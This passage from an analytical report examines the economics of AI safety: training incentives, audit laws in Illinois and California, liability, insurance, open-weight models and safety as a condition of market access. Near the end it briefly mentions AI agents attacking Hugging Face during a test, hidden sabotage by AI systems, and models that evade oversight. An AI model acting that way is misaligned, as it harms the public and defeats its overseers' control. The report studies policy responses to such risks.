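Here k is the number of examples the client uses, n is the number the provider uses, and λ is the client's cost per example. L sets how much the client loses from accidents, including profits lost to rivals with lower costs. The exponent ρ is below one because the provider's general examples are less useful to a particular client than the client's own. As before, β sets how fast training helps.

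Suppose a client's losses are $16 million divided by the number of training examples in thousands, so that doubling the training halves the losses (β = 1), and each thousand examples costs $10,000. The client minimizes the sum of training costs and losses by using 40,000 examples, which cost $400,000 and leave $400,000 of losses. If the provider has already done training worth 15,000 examples to this client, the client adds only 25,000. The provider's training saves the client $150,000 but doesn't make the chatbot any safer. The chatbot would be safer only if the provider's training were worth more than 40,000 examples to the client.

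The provider may do too little safety training because it receives only part of the benefit. For example, its next dollar of training might save five clients 40 cents each, or $2 in total. If each client pays half its saving to the provider in higher fees, the provider gets back only $1, so it stops there. The industry would gain if it continued until the last dollar spent saved the clients only $1 in total. The clients can do the remaining training themselves. The product is then just as safe, but the industry wastes money because five firms pay separately for similar training.

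Competition pushes the clients in the other direction. A travel agency with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs and can take customers from other agencies. That is a gain for the agency but partly a loss for its rivals, so the agency values safety more than the industry as a whole does. Applying Tsoy's formulas to five client firms, again with β = 1, gives these results:

| Similarity of the firms' products (0 to 1) | Training compared with what maximises industry profit | Training compared with what is best for companies and consumers together |
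|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

The last column includes what consumers gain from the products but not any harm they suffer from accidents. Including that harm would often raise the ideal amount of training, so the "9% more" may not be too much. More competitors don't always mean more safety. In Tsoy's model, each client trains less as the number of firms grows, because each sells less and has less profit to protect.

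A minimum standard changes nothing if firms already exceed it. The following table continues the earlier example, assuming that the chatbot saves the client $1 million before safety costs and that the provider adds no training:

| Minimum number of examples | Training cost | Accident losses | Client's gain from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 40,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
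| 60,000 | $600,000 | $267,000 | $133,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $160,000 | −$160,000 |

The middle standard makes the chatbot safer at a modest cost. Under the strictest standard, the client is better off without the chatbot. The provider can also leave the market if a standard costs it more than it can recover in fees.

In Tsoy's model, a moderate standard for the provider can increase the industry's total profit, because it forces the provider to do training that the clients want but cannot obtain by negotiating separately. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce standards perfectly. He notes that *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a different model, in which weak rules can lower safety.

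The model also excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors, such as bad advice about a cancelled booking, which become rarer fairly predictably as firms add training examples. Nobody can similarly predict how much extra training would reduce hidden sabotage by an AI system, and client firms would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. The finding that competing clients may overinvest in safety is therefore little reason to expect them to invest enough in preventing catastrophes.

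### Standards and audits

Even buyers who want safety often cannot tell which system is safer. Suppose customers would pay $110 for a safe system and $90 for an unsafe one. If they can't tell them apart and expect half to be safe, they will pay about $100 for either. A developer that spends an extra $15 per system on safety then can't charge more for it. If a credible audit costs $2 per system, the safe developer can charge $110 and, after paying for safety and the audit, earn $3 more per system than its unsafe rival, which can now charge only $90.

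Auditors need a standard to check companies against. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. An outside body can certify that a company follows it. The certificate covers how the company manages AI and does not establish that a particular model resists attacks, but it can still save money if it replaces separate questionnaires from dozens of customers.

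The European Union intends its delayed technical standards to have more legal force. Companies that follow officially recognised standards are presumed to meet the matching duties in the AI Act.

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by making audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 315 covers developers that meet the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's SB 53. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send it to the state and publish a version with sensitive material removed.

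A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $2 million and the state treated a missed audit as one violation, skipping the first audit could be cheaper than paying for it, but skipping later ones would cost more than doing them if the state imposed the full penalty. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent, since customers would know that the company had refused an inspection.

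California chose to organise the market for auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. *SB 813* (2026), whose signed text GovBuddy reproduces, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". These organizations can accept payment from the companies they examine, but not on terms that depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

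An earlier version of SB 813 could have done more than the signed law to reward careful developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting the law's requirements and another for systems that substantially exceeded them. Developers could have used the second set to advertise safety beyond the minimum. The signed law includes neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

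The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts audits covered by the law must be on a state register from January 2029. Auditors cannot seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, which would have given them less reason to please a possible future employer.

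Companies have also made voluntary commitments. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to Dario Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

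Few of these measures bind developers yet:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | First duties from January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state agency, and auditors that choose to seek its approval | Takes effect in January 2027, criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Compulsory registration from January 2029 |
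| White House accord | Nobody | Signed in September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody, since they rest on company promises | Promised in September 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Available since 2023 |
| European technical standards | Nobody directly, but they help firms meet binding duties | Late; the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

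### Liability and insurance

Liability directly raises the cost of unsafe AI to its developer. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage to outsiders. If courts would make the developer pay in full, its expected cost is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk saves an expected $5 million a year, so it is worth buying for $4 million. If the developer never has to pay for the damage, buying the safeguard loses it $4 million.

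Moving liability from one company to another may achieve much less. Tsoy finds that if a regulator transfers part of the existing accident cost from client firms to the provider, the provider charges higher fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same. New liability for harms that nobody was paying for can increase safety spending, as long as training can prevent most of those harms. If training can't prevent most of them, the new liability mainly makes AI less profitable, which gives companies less reason to invest in it.

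MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only attorneys general can enforce the new frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so victims can't sue directly under them. They can still bring claims under other laws. Under California's SB 813, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A careful company can therefore use a good audit in its defence, but the audit doesn't make it immune from liability.

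The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would have offered developers much stronger protection. A frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would encourage companies to publish these documents but remove much of the financial reason to do more than avoid recklessness.

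Liability is also weak against the largest disasters. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion in damage can pay at most about a tenth of it. The threat of a lawsuit gives the company only a small part of the incentive it should have to prevent such a disaster, and the people harmed bear most of the loss.

Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into an annual premium. If a hospital has a 1% annual chance of a $50 million claim, an insurer needs at least $500,000 a year to cover it. A safer AI system that halves that chance could save the hospital $250,000 a year, and the hospital might share the savings with the developer by paying more for the system. The insurer can only lower the premium if it knows which systems are safer, so insurance depends on the same tests and audits that buyers need.

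AI is difficult to insure partly because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. If accidents are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If one flaw in a shared model causes every accident at once, the insurer pays $10 billion in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. The average yearly cost is the same, but far fewer insurers could survive a $10 billion year.

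Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to ordinary business liability policies. An exclusion may lead a customer to choose a safer model or demand that the developer pay for accidents. But it can also leave victims with nobody able to compensate them, and it doesn't reward careful developers with lower premiums.

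### Incumbents, paperwork and open models

Large companies may use safety rules to shut out competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let AI companies "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of American calls for slower development suspicious because cheaper Chinese models are taking business from American companies. Both also think many of the safety concerns are sincere.

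Self-interest can lead companies to support useful rules as well as harmful ones. The National argues that companies want common rules partly so that no single firm bears the cost of restraint alone, as the race models also predict. It therefore makes sense to consider how a rule affects the companies that support it. A compulsory outside audit costs OpenAI and Anthropic money and exposes their failures. A ban on releasing model parameters would mostly hurt their competitors, so it needs stronger evidence of danger.

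The high revenue threshold in Illinois spares small developers, and the state can charge large developers for the cost of running the law. California's SB 813 requires working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, but this may still favour incumbents, who can more easily send engineers to meetings. Standards that specify a result, such as how many attacks a system must resist, leave more room for new methods than standards that require the techniques large companies already use.

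Audits can also end up checking paperwork rather than safety. Illinois requires each developer to write its own safety framework, and a large part of the audit checks whether the developer followed it. If one company promises 20 hours of testing for each model and does all 20, while another promises 2,000 hours and does 1,900, only the second has deviated from its framework, although it tested its model far more thoroughly.

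Publishing the frameworks helps because customers and journalists can see when one company has promised much less than others. Illinois also requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier safety and to recommend improvements. Few auditors have that expertise yet, which is one reason the delay until 2028 is useful. Embedded evaluators could find problems that a yearly audit misses, provided they can examine whatever they choose and publish what they find. They have much less power if the company can end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings.

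Foreign and open-weight developers may avoid these costs altogether. Users can alter an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and Tom's Hardware reports that many such models are available on Hugging Face. A standard for the original developer does little to stop users from altering the model later.

The price difference between open and closed models can be much larger than the cost of compliance. If a closed model costs $100 to use, including $2 for safety, and an open one costs $40, removing the $2 would hardly help the closed model compete. Governments can also apply standards to businesses that use AI in hospitals or banks, whichever model they choose. In Tsoy's model, an open alternative lowers the fee a provider can charge without changing how much safety training it does. But with a lower fee, the provider can't afford to meet as strict a standard and stay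 in the market.

Some foreign developers are working on safety. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has set up an alignment team to study risks from more capable systems. A new team is weak evidence of what the company will do when safety conflicts with sales, but it suggests that some Chinese developers could meet a shared standard if they needed to.

### Safety as a condition of market access

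Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil join with members of the European Union to bring foreign AI developers under common rules. Under their plan, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), companies could sell in these countries' combined markets only if they tested their models before release and passed independent audits. LaForge and Orr want the countries to agree on a common programme before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

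The plan depends on the size of the combined market. Suppose a developer has $70 billion in annual revenue, keeps half of it as profit after paying to run its models, and would spend $500 million a year to meet the shared requirements. A country that provides 1% of its revenue brings in $350 million in profit, so the developer would do better to leave than comply. A group of countries that provides 30% brings in $10.5 billion, far more than the requirements cost.

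American states offer some evidence that this can work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice, because developers will sell the same models there as elsewhere. Developing a separate model for each market would usually cost more than meeting the strictest rules everywhere. But the leading American developers are based in the same country as these states, so they would find it unusually difficult to leave them.

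In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers this pursuit of leverage unrealistic and wants safety advocates in these countries to concentrate on making AI work well where people use it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* supports collective action but recommends modest aims, such as preserving a choice of suppliers and enough bargaining power to avoid subordination to the United States or China.

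Their caution seems justified for requirements that would seriously slow development. Tom's Hardware reports complaints that the AI Act delays access to the newest models for Europe's 450 million people. If a group of countries had to wait six months for a much better model, each government would be tempted to leave the group to get it sooner. The plan is more promising for cheap tests and audits that cause only short delays, because members lose less by staying and developers gain less by refusing them.

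A condition on sales that covers only the models a company sells also misses the models it uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models that evade oversight. A group of countries could make similar precautions a condition of access, but it would need inspectors inside laboratories in the United States and China to know whether developers were following them.
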